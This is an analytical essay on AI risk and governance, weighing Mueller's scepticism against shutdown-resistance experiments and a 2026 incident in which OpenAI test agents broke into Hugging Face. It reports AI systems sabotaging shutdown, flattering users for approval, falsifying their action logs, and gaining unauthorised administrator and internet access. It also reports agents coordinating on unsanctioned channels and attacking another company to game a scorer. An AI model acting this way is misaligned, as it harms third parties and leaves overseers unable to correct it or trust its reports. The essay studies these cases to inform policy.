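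All this describes what would be useful to a system, which may not be what the system does. Chess programs have had a clear goal for decades, but none has resisted being switched off, because they can only choose moves on a board and have no information about the computer they run on. The argument is stronger for agents, AI systems that can run programs and use the internet over many steps, because some of their available actions do affect whether they keep running.

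### The shutdown experiment

Mueller discusses one laboratory test of these ideas. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers had also told them to allow a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, its codex-mini in 12 and its o4-mini in one.

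Mueller attributes this to conflicting instructions. The researchers had asked a model to finish the problems and to let the shutdown go ahead, and it could not do both.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tested almost exactly this explanation. The team built a similar setup and ran the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

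| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice partway through the problems | 7% |
| The same, with advance instructions to comply | 84% |
| Instructions that shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown notice only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% is less serious than it looks because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early or save them, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied every time too. Palisade tried clearer wording of its own and still saw some resistance, and Google DeepMind found the same when it used Palisade's wording. The results evidently depend heavily on the exact phrasing.

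These results support Mueller. A model with a strong urge to survive should have resisted most when it learned it was about to be replaced, but the tested model didn't resist at all. Google DeepMind concluded that the setup is better evidence of accidents from unclear instructions than of a model with its own agenda, though it did not rule out a mild preference for continuing to run.

But the results also fit Omohundro's argument, which doesn't assume an urge to survive. A system that blocks a shutdown only to finish its task should comply once the task is done, or once obedience counts for more than the task, and Gemini complied in both cases. A reader made this point in a comment on Google DeepMind's post and added that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful step that a capable system might find useful. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish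 a particular task is different from a general tendency to resist it, and that the experiment offers no evidence of a general tendency. The reader thought that task-specific resistance would become general as systems reasoned further ahead. The experiment can't settle that, and many of the models' written thoughts suggest that they treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle.

Other laboratory studies have reported deception and disobedience. In University of California research described by Fortune (2026), for example, models acted to keep other models from being shut down. Such studies share the problem that researchers staged the scenarios.

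### Reward hacking outside the laboratory

Mueller wrote in 2025 that "none of this scheming or reward hacking has shown up in production AI applications". Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that a system's developers or users would reject, and production applications are those that customers use. The claim is too strong about reward hacking but more defensible about scheming.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This was reward hacking in a product used by millions of people, since the model was earning approval without being more helpful. The episode also illustrates Mueller's point about correction, because users complained and the company reversed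 the change.

Agents offer more room for such behaviour. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that today's agents have a strong tendency towards reward hacking. She mentioned cases of agents deleting off-limits data and renaming files to mislead testers. Her examples involve testers, so they don't directly contradict a claim about products.

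Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security*, a summary of a conference discussion, describes an incident closer to ordinary use. A speaker said that OpenClaw, an AI agent, submitted code to an open-source project and, after the project rejected the code, wrote and promoted a blog post criticising the developer without anyone telling it to. But this is a second-hand anecdote about one agent, and the post was public, so it hardly counts as scheming.

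The small number of known cases is weak evidence either way, because companies decide which ones to report. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* reports that thousands of experimental OpenAI agents used an old German programming wiki in May and June 2026 to exchange information for their tests. They posted about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names. OpenAI knew about the posts but disclosed them only after outsiders had found them.

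### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test made up of hacking puzzles. The company had meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. It had also reduced the usual safeguards so that the models would attempt the puzzles. Some of the puzzles mistakenly had no solution.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, working with Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

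Many of the agents had impossible puzzles and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Toner reported in July that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers, but METR concluded in August that they were mainly looking for clues to how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the required answers without solving the puzzles. They didn't rely on it because they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers, but OpenAI had never installed such a check. Hundreds of agents therefore carried out a real attack on another company, even though their strategy was flawed and the obstacle they were trying to get around did not exist.

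Words like "looking for" and "expected" are shorthand for patterns in the agents' actions and reasoning text. That text is imperfect evidence of how a model arrives at an action. Still, METR found passages in which agents noted that the attack was outside their assigned task, and they joined it anyway. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain the July case less well than they explain the shutdown experiment.

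At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified parts of it. The falsifications METR saw were small trials. The agents that explained themselves were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. That is deception in a limited sense, though a falsified record would mislead a human investigator just as well.

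Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own puzzles, because the results would help the others. An agent that only maximised its own score would not do this. A likely explanation is that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another, as the company itself found. OpenAI added, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks as they put more effort into reasoning.

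METR's investigation had clear limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. They could not run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on AI tools that they said were often unreliable. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the two questions that matter most to the dispute with Mueller.

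This was also not quite a production application. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* estimates that this model ran about 95% of the agents involved. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, though in this test it too had reduced safeguards. Mueller's sentence is therefore consistent with the incident if read literally. But the agents broke into systems that Hugging Face's customers depended on, so the distinction between testing and production offers outsiders little protection. Toner mainly objects that existing policy concentrates on tests before release and neglects what companies do with unreleased models.

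### Human error or unauthorised action?

Many critics of the existential-risk framing blame OpenAI's managers and engineers. In Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, the main evidence is a chronology drawn largely from the company's own disclosures:

- **26 May:** Staff saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. They did not shut anything down.
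- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5–7 July:** Another alarm revealed that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing.
- **10–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July.
- **20 July:** OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible.
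- **23–29 July:** OpenAI shut down the research models, then stopped training, and finally found one version still running.

Forty-five days passed between the first sign and the start of the break-in. Monitoring tools and staff detected the agents several times. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI accepted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

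Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, she says that talk of autonomy and intent is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and advertises its models as unstoppable. Cahoon and Sparacino (2026) report in *AI Governance* that David Hoffman of Duke University also sees a failure of governance and wants outside oversight of such tests. Ann Dooms of VUB, a university in Brussels, criticised a popular podcaster's description of the agents as three successive "AI civilisations".

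The other reading is that the agents did something nobody had authorised, and that better engineering would have contained the problem without removing its cause. Toner wrote that the best scientists in the field still don't know how to prevent such behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* similarly says that the software pursued its objective far beyond what researchers had intended.

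Much of this disagreement is about responsibility, and the critics have the better case there. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite whatever the dog was thinking. Similarly, regulators can hold OpenAI responsible without deciding whether its agents had goals. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably worry that investigators who start by trying to explain the model's behaviour will end up producing arguments for the company's defence.

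But blaming OpenAI doesn't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Khlaaf distinguished real autonomy from "faulty reward functions", meaning badly designed scores. People worried about misalignment see a faulty reward function as the source of the problem. Khlaaf and Toner could agree on nearly every fact and still disagree about whether more capable systems will be harder to correct.

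Mueller and the Internet Governance Project do not appear to have published a response to the incident. Konstantinos Komaitis, another scholar of internet governance and formerly of the Internet Society, responded within a day of OpenAI's disclosure. In *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, Komaitis (2026) argued that the internet has good ways to establish who is connecting but poor ways to establish whether an agent is acting within the authority someone gave it. He fears that governments will respond by closing off parts of the network, when they should keep it open and make it more trustworthy. He takes the agents' independence more seriously than Khlaaf does, but he treats it as a problem of permissions and accountability, which is close to how Mueller approaches AI in general.

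### From unauthorised action to extinction

Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their own systems had misbehaved in ways similar to July's events, ITPro reports. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further security incidents involving OpenAI, and in September the company disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

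Together they are good evidence for part of Omohundro's argument. The agents obtained administrator control and internet access, which were useful for the task, although nobody had told them to. They also used computing capacity that a stranger had rented from another company. On the German wiki, some agents made backup pages in case moderators deleted their posts. These are small examples of gathering resources and guarding against interference, neither of which required a will to live.

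The agents' behavior isn't evidence that they had acquired an independent final goal. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI maintains the agents were trying to solve the puzzles it had set them and treated restrictions as obstacles. METR's findings mostly fit that account. Mueller can fairly say that he has yet to see a flaw in a reward lead an AI system to develop a goal of its own. But the extinction argument doesn't require such a goal, because an assigned goal that is slightly wrong would be enough.

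It does need a system that people can't stop, and the July agents were nowhere near that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. The weights, the numbers that make up a model, stayed on the company's own machines, which an employee could have unplugged. The agents were acting to pass a test. An agent that meant to outlast its developers would have had to move the weights elsewhere, and would then have faced the physical limits that Mueller stresses.

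One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This claim depends on a forecast that later agents will be more capable and better at hiding what they do. The forecast may be right, but the incident can't confirm it, since these agents left more than a thousand long transcripts in which they discussed their plans.

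Mueller's confidence in human correction holds up less well than his doubts about independent goals. People did stop the agents in the end, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. But the attack had already lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day, a week before OpenAI confirmed whose agents they were.

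## Is "AI" a single thing that can be governed?

The July break-in left American legislators arguing about whether AI needs its own laws. At a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December 2026, Democrats signalled they wanted new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that federal agencies weren't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Members suggested that current legislation might be enough to deal with AI-driven attacks (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

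Mueller also distrusts new laws for AI, but for the more radical reason that he thinks the word covers too many different things for any law to sensibly govern them all. He argues this in *It's Just Distributed Computing*, a 2025 article in *Telecommunications Policy* that takes up the argument of his 2024 working paper.

### Four parts of one system

Mueller regards AI as a general function of the digital ecosystem, the worldwide system of distributed computing, in which many networked computers share work. Mueller says primitive forms of AI have existed since the 1950s.

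AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012, illustrates this. Its three developers in Toronto won an annual contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their basic training method was decades old, but the data and the chips were new. The table, which follows Mueller's working paper, lists what they took from each of the ecosystem's four parts and what a government would have to regulate to control AI through that part.

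| Part | What AlexNet took from it | What a government would have to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.2 million labelled photographs | The collection and use of data |
| Networks | The web, as a source of photographs and of people to label them | Internet services and cloud providers |
| Computing power | Two graphics cards made for video games | The production and sale of chips and other devices |
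| Software | A program built on a training method from the 1980s | The writing and distribution of software |

Mueller also argues that the policy problems are old. He uses three short case studies to show that large-scale machine learning has been part of the digital ecosystem since the rise of the internet, and that it raised the same worries then as "AI" does now. Disputes over copyright and bias fit this argument. American authors sued Google in 2005 for scanning millions of books without permission, and ten years later an appeals court ruled that the copying was fair use. Courts now face a similar question about books used to train language models. In 2013, years before bias in chatbots became a concern, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements hinting at an arrest record.

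Judges and regulators can work from such precedents, but these can't show that every problem is old. Cars grew out of carriages and stationary engines, yet legislators still had to invent the driving licence. Google's book scanner copied what its engineers told it to copy, so it didn't raise the problem of a system that could attack another company to get a missing book.

### Does governing AI mean governing all computing?

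If machine learning needs all four parts of the ecosystem, Mueller argues, a rule that covers only one can be evaded. People who can't buy the chips can rent them over a network, and a company that can't train a model can download someone else's. To close every gap, a government would need authority over all four parts, which people also use for email, banking and newspapers.

Mueller compares five proposals for governing AI with the four parts and concludes that they amount to "total control of distributed computing". In the working paper, he warns that such control would harm free expression, competition and experimentation, and points out that no state has authority over the entire system.

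Britain's AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was only four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. A government that wanted to stop anyone, anywhere, from having a certain capability would therefore gain only a few months by restricting the leading American models, unless it also controlled what people download and run.

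Most rules don't require control over everyone's computers. A law that makes a large developer publish its safety tests can be useful even if some developers abroad ignore it, just as tax law can work without the authorities watching every transaction. Mueller's inference is therefore a serious objection to a worldwide ban but a weak one to a disclosure requirement, although his phrase "governing AI" covers both.

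On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, it asks companies to let the government examine their most powerful models up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that participation is voluntary and that the order creates no licensing requirement.

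Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models to bar foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes this as what the order had promised not to do. Strictly, the order said only that the section itself created no licence. But all the models' users lost access for up to eighteen days, whether they were using them to look for software flaws or to translate text.

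### Who built the weather machine?

Mueller uses a thought experiment about weather control to explain what he thinks discussions of misalignment leave out. In it, a machine controls the weather but its goals are slightly wrong, so it might flood an inhabited valley when told to end a drought. Mueller asks who built the power to control the weather, and who holds them to account.

From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and wash out enemy supply routes. A 1977 treaty banned hostile uses of weather modification, and a 1971 US law requires anyone who tries to change the weather to report it to the federal government. These rules apply whether a person or a computer program chooses which clouds to seed. Real power over the weather would be dangerous in human hands too, and a machine could have it only if somebody supplied the aircraft,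 chemicals, money and official permission.

But a fully accountable owner can still misjudge what the software will do, and a court can only punish that mistake afterwards. The example also assumes that a machine has only the powers people knowingly give it. OpenAI's agents, however, gained administrator control of a system that nobody had given them. Someone worried about misalignment would want to know what a program might do with equipment that another organisation built and connected to the internet.

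Even so, Mueller's question suggests a practical safeguard. The aircraft's operator can require a person to approve each flight, which would help against a bad program, a careless employee or a thief with a password.

### Rules for each use

Mueller would regulate particular applications of machine learning and leave each to people who understand the field. Regulators already do much of this.

Driverless cars are a clear example of a technology that can be regulated without first defining artificial intelligence. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Within weeks, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars.

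A single accuracy standard for "AI" would make little sense, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. In 2018 the American drug regulator, the FDA, authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could screen for a diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial with 900 patients, it caught about 87% of those with more than a mild form of the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. If 200 of every 1,000 patients have more than a mild form, the device misses about 26 of them and sends about 80 of the others for an examination they don't need. An eye doctor can judge whether that is acceptable, given that a false alarm takes up an afternoon and a missed case may lead to loss of sight. The same error rates would be intolerable in a car's brakes but would hardly matter in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

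In August 2003 a fault in ordinary software disabled the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, and operators didn't notice the growing problems on the power grid. The blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory. A utility that uses machine learning to make some decisions is still responsible for meeting those standards.

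Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, favour similar remedies. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* lists consumer protection by the Federal Trade Commission, antitrust law, and audits for bias in hiring software, as New York City requires. The New York law suggests that even a rule well suited to its subject can achieve very little if nobody enforces it. When researchers from Cornell University and two non-profit groups checked 391 employers early in 2024, they found published audits at only 18. Some of the rest may not have used such software, but the law largely left employers to decide whether it applied to them.

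### Cybersecurity as a test

Computer security has had shared institutions for decades, and AI has recently put them under great strain. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to twelve partner organisations and more than forty others that maintain important software. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations in fifteen countries in June.

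Mueller's research group analysed the project that April in *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026). The published text still contains drafting prompts, so a chatbot probably wrote part of it, but the economic argument is worth following.

It starts with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. Bounties were high because few people could find serious flaws in well-tested software. Mythos made such flaws much cheaper to find. A thousand runs over the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but this figure is a bit misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If there were 40 findings, the average cost was under $500 each, which is still very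 little for a serious flaw.

Someone then has to repair the flaws. Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, had AI agents write patches for 63 real software crashes. The best setups repaired about 71% correctly, up from 52% a year earlier. But around 20% of the patches were wrong despite passing every automated check. Some changed the program's normal behavior, and others hid the symptom without fixing the cause. The researchers had to review all 630 patches by hand to find these errors. There are now too few people who know a piece of software well enough to tell a good repair from a plausible one.

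The Internet Governance Project expects the market to adapt, with bounty programmes paying for a flaw together with a tested patch, and more firms selling verification. It treats Glasswing as a "transitional institution", a club that makes sense while few organisations have such a model. Earlier security clubs include the Conficker Working Group, in which companies cooperated against a computer worm in 2009. The Project also acknowledges a problem with Glasswing, which is that Anthropic finds the flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who may use the model, while the bounty market spreads those jobs among independent parties. Fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found were patched at the time.

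This supports Mueller up to a point. The useful work lies with people who maintain particular programs, and no central AI regulator could do it for them. But the article says that existing institutions have not yet adapted, and other analysts doubt that they will adapt fast enough. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that frontier models help both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers. The June executive order sets up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, yet *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that it provides no route for disclosing what the models find. The flood of reports will go to channels built for the pace of human researchers. Nicholas Leiserson, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*, was alarmed that the Treasury, which specialises in neither AI nor cybersecurity, would lead the clearinghouse.

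The Hugging Face attack exposes a different gap. The main American law against hacking punishes anyone who *intentionally* enters a computer without permission. Hundreds of agents entered Hugging Face's computers without permission, but prosecutors would struggle to name a person at OpenAI who intended it. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence. The Republicans at the December hearing may be right that agencies neglect existing laws, but Congress wrote this one with human intruders in mind.

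### Why regulate the model?

Cybersecurity is also hard to regulate sector by sector, because hospitals, banks and power stations run much of the same software. The argument for regulating AI models themselves starts from the same overlap between sectors. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes today's advanced models as general-purpose tools whose uses people are still discovering and whose full capabilities are hard to grasp.

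A hospital, a school and a bank may all build services on one model. If its developer makes a bad change, as OpenAI did when it trained ChatGPT to flatter people, all three get the fault at once. Each sector's regulator could test the model separately, but they would repeat one another's work. None could repair the model, because only the developer can see the training data and change the weights. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator would have only a handful of firms to supervise. Some uses belong to no sector, as when a person asks the same chatbot for legal advice and for comfort without involving a lawyer or therapist.

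Rules on products also take effect too late to prevent some dangers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

Mueller could answer that none of this is peculiar to AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks, and the failure had nothing to do with machine learning. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI is unique, but a poor argument against rules for shared components, because the outage shows that they can fail across many sectors at once. In other fields, governments already combine rules for shared inputs with rules for particular uses. In the European Union, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year must normally register it and supply safety data, however its customers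 use it, and separate laws limit what may go into toys or cosmetics.

Rules for AI models have a weakness, though. Testers can't foresee every use, and the harm in an answer often depends on who is asking. A nurse and a poisoner may both want to know the lethal dose of a drug. A rule strict enough to stop the poisoner would make the model less useful to the nurse, while a hospital can check that the person asking is on its staff.

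### Laws that combine both approaches

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates both uses and models. Much of it covers uses, with strict duties on software for purposes such as screening job applicants, marking exams or running critical infrastructure, and outright bans on a few practices. A separate chapter requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested a model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits. The last duty supports the rules on uses, because a firm that sells hiring software can't meet its own obligations if it knows nothing about the model its product is built on.

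Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, run adversarial tests, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is six operations for each weight and each token (a word or fragment of one) in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about

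6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is more than three times the European threshold. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, starts at 10²⁶, so the same model would escape it. Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. Legislators chose them to catch a few large developers and leave everyone else alone, which makes the laws much narrower than the total control that Mueller fears.

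California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, lists Illinois's SB 315 as another disclosure law. These states also regulate how AI is used. California doesn't let health insurers deny care based only on an algorithm's decision, and Illinois bars AI systems from acting as therapists.

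The laws are weakest on danger before release. The European Act exempts research and testing on a model that is not yet on the market, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers an internal prototype. California goes further and requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The July attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

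Digital Applied reports that Anthropic supported all three state laws. By June 2026 the company wanted considerably stronger regulation, including government authority to block models that fail their tests.

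## Would pauses, licences and controls on computing power work?

Most existing laws on frontier models require developers to publish plans and report incidents. Someone who expects extinction wants more, because a report filed within 15 days is no use if the harm is permanent. The stronger proposals would let somebody stop a model through a moratorium on development, a licence required before developers go ahead, or control over the chips needed for training. Mueller objects that such measures would either fail or succeed only with unacceptable consequences.

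### Moratoria and licences

A moratorium stops work above a stated limit until a date or until some condition is met. The 2023 pause letter set the limit at GPT-4 and the period at six months. A fixed period is simple, but it may end with nothing solved. A condition makes more sense and is much harder to write. Hahn asks in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* what safety research would have to achieve before work could resume, and who would verify it. He argues that without answers, a pause merely defers the problem.

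Some moratoria target data centres, such as the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in the US Congress in early 2026. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) criticises the bill from the left as a tempting shortcut that would not create democratic oversight of AI. A ban on new construction also wouldn't stop anyone from training a model in an existing data centre or in another country.

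A licence requires the developer to satisfy an authority before proceeding. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, cites two precedents: pharmaceutical companies can't approve their own drugs, and Boeing can't certify its own aircraft.

It is harder to say what an AI developer should have to prove. A drug regulator asks whether a drug works against a named disease in a particular group of patients, but a general-purpose model has no such defined use. Timing is also a problem, because a licence to release a model would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. A licence to start training would have, but at that stage there is no model to test. The authority could only judge the developer's precautions, much as nuclear regulators review a reactor's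 design before anyone builds it.

### Why chips are easier to control

Compute controls limit or monitor AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. A government can use them alone or to enforce a moratorium or licence. Girish Sastry and colleagues set out the standard argument in a 2024 paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes the four properties on which they rely:

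- Large numbers of chips are detectable, because they need big buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity.
- Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can keep them from a buyer. Nobody can do that with a file that is already online.
- They are quantifiable, so an inspector can count them and estimate how much computing they can do.
- Their supply chain is extremely concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the best ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest patterns.

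A rough calculation shows how visible a large training run is. Take the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and assume that an H100 chip manages 40% of its nominal 10¹⁵ operations a second. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At 700 watts each, they draw about 22 megawatts before cooling, as much as some 18,000 American homes. That is hard to hide.

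It will get easier, though. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months. If that continued for five years, matching the model in the example would take only about 230 of the same chips. The estimate is very uncertain, and its range of 5.3 to 13 months gives anything from 13 to 1,300 chips. Large developers also benefit from better methods, so controls on chips could still hold back the best models, but they are much less suited to keeping a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands.

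Some dangerous abilities may already be out of reach of such controls. Researchers at the University of Toronto used a cheap, openly available AI tool to build a computer worm that adapts its hacking strategy as it spreads, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. They kept the worm in a laboratory. Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, stressed that smaller models also pose a security problem.

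The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but China's GLM-5.2 was only months behind the frontier in 2026. The controls evidently didn't stop Chinese developers. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because the gap might have been smaller without them.

### The pause as a game

Mueller argues against a moratorium in his 2025 *Telecommunications Policy* article, in a passage the Internet Governance Project reprinted in June 2026. He argues that the leading states don't trust one another enough to stop, would each gain by defecting, and wouldn't want to open their hardware and software to foreign inspectors. Even if inspectors caught a large state cheating, nobody could force it to comply. An effective pause would also require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. In the abstract of a 2025 conference paper, Mueller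 adds that the centralised power such proposals need could backfire on the people who want it.

The claim about defection is easier to judge as a small game with invented payoffs. Two states can each pause or race. In the first version, racing carries no risk of disaster. If both pause, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it takes the lead and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and both spend heavily, so each gets 1.

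| What the states do | No risk of disaster | 10% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other pauses | Racer 5, other 0 | Racer −5, other −10 |
| Both race | 1 each | −9 each |

With no risk, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Mueller describes.

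Now suppose that any racing, by one state or both, carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 100 points. That takes 10 points off every outcome except the mutual pause. The pause is now stable, because a state that breaks it gets −5 rather than the 3 it would get by keeping it. But mutual racing is stable too. A state that stops alone gets −10, one point less than if it kept racing, because it runs the same risk and also falls behind. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can only catch a stag together.

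In this example, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk of disaster exceeds 2%. At 1%, a state that races alone gets 5 − 1 = 4, which is more than the 3 it gets if both pause. Above 2%, a state will pause if it is confident enough that the other will. At 3% it has to think the other more likely than not to pause, while at 10% any chance above one in nine is enough. The case for pausing is stronger if a second racer adds to the danger. If one racer meant a 5% risk and two meant 10%, each state would do better to pause whatever the other did.

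However, both states have to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 1%, it will race, and in the original example the other then does slightly better by racing too. Hahn calls compliance with a pause "strategically irrational" for the United States and China. That is true if their governments see little risk of disaster, and Trump's rejection of global regulation suggests that his does, but compliance could become rational if they became frightened. Mueller's objection to a pause therefore relies more than it first appears on his separate argument that the danger is an illusion.

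Whether a state keeps to a pause depends as much on what it could gain by racing as on the risk of disaster. If the leader in AI could dominate its rival permanently, racing alone might be worth 50 points instead of 5. A state would then break the pause unless the risk of disaster was above 47%. People who warn of existential risk often believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, which makes restraint easier, but also that whoever controlled it could rule everyone, which makes restraint much harder.

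### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, deals with the same problem from a developer's side. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and warned that recursive self-improvement might arrive before most institutions were ready. Anthropic wrote only that it would be good for the world "to have the option" to slow or pause, though Hahn and many others describe the document as a call for a pause.

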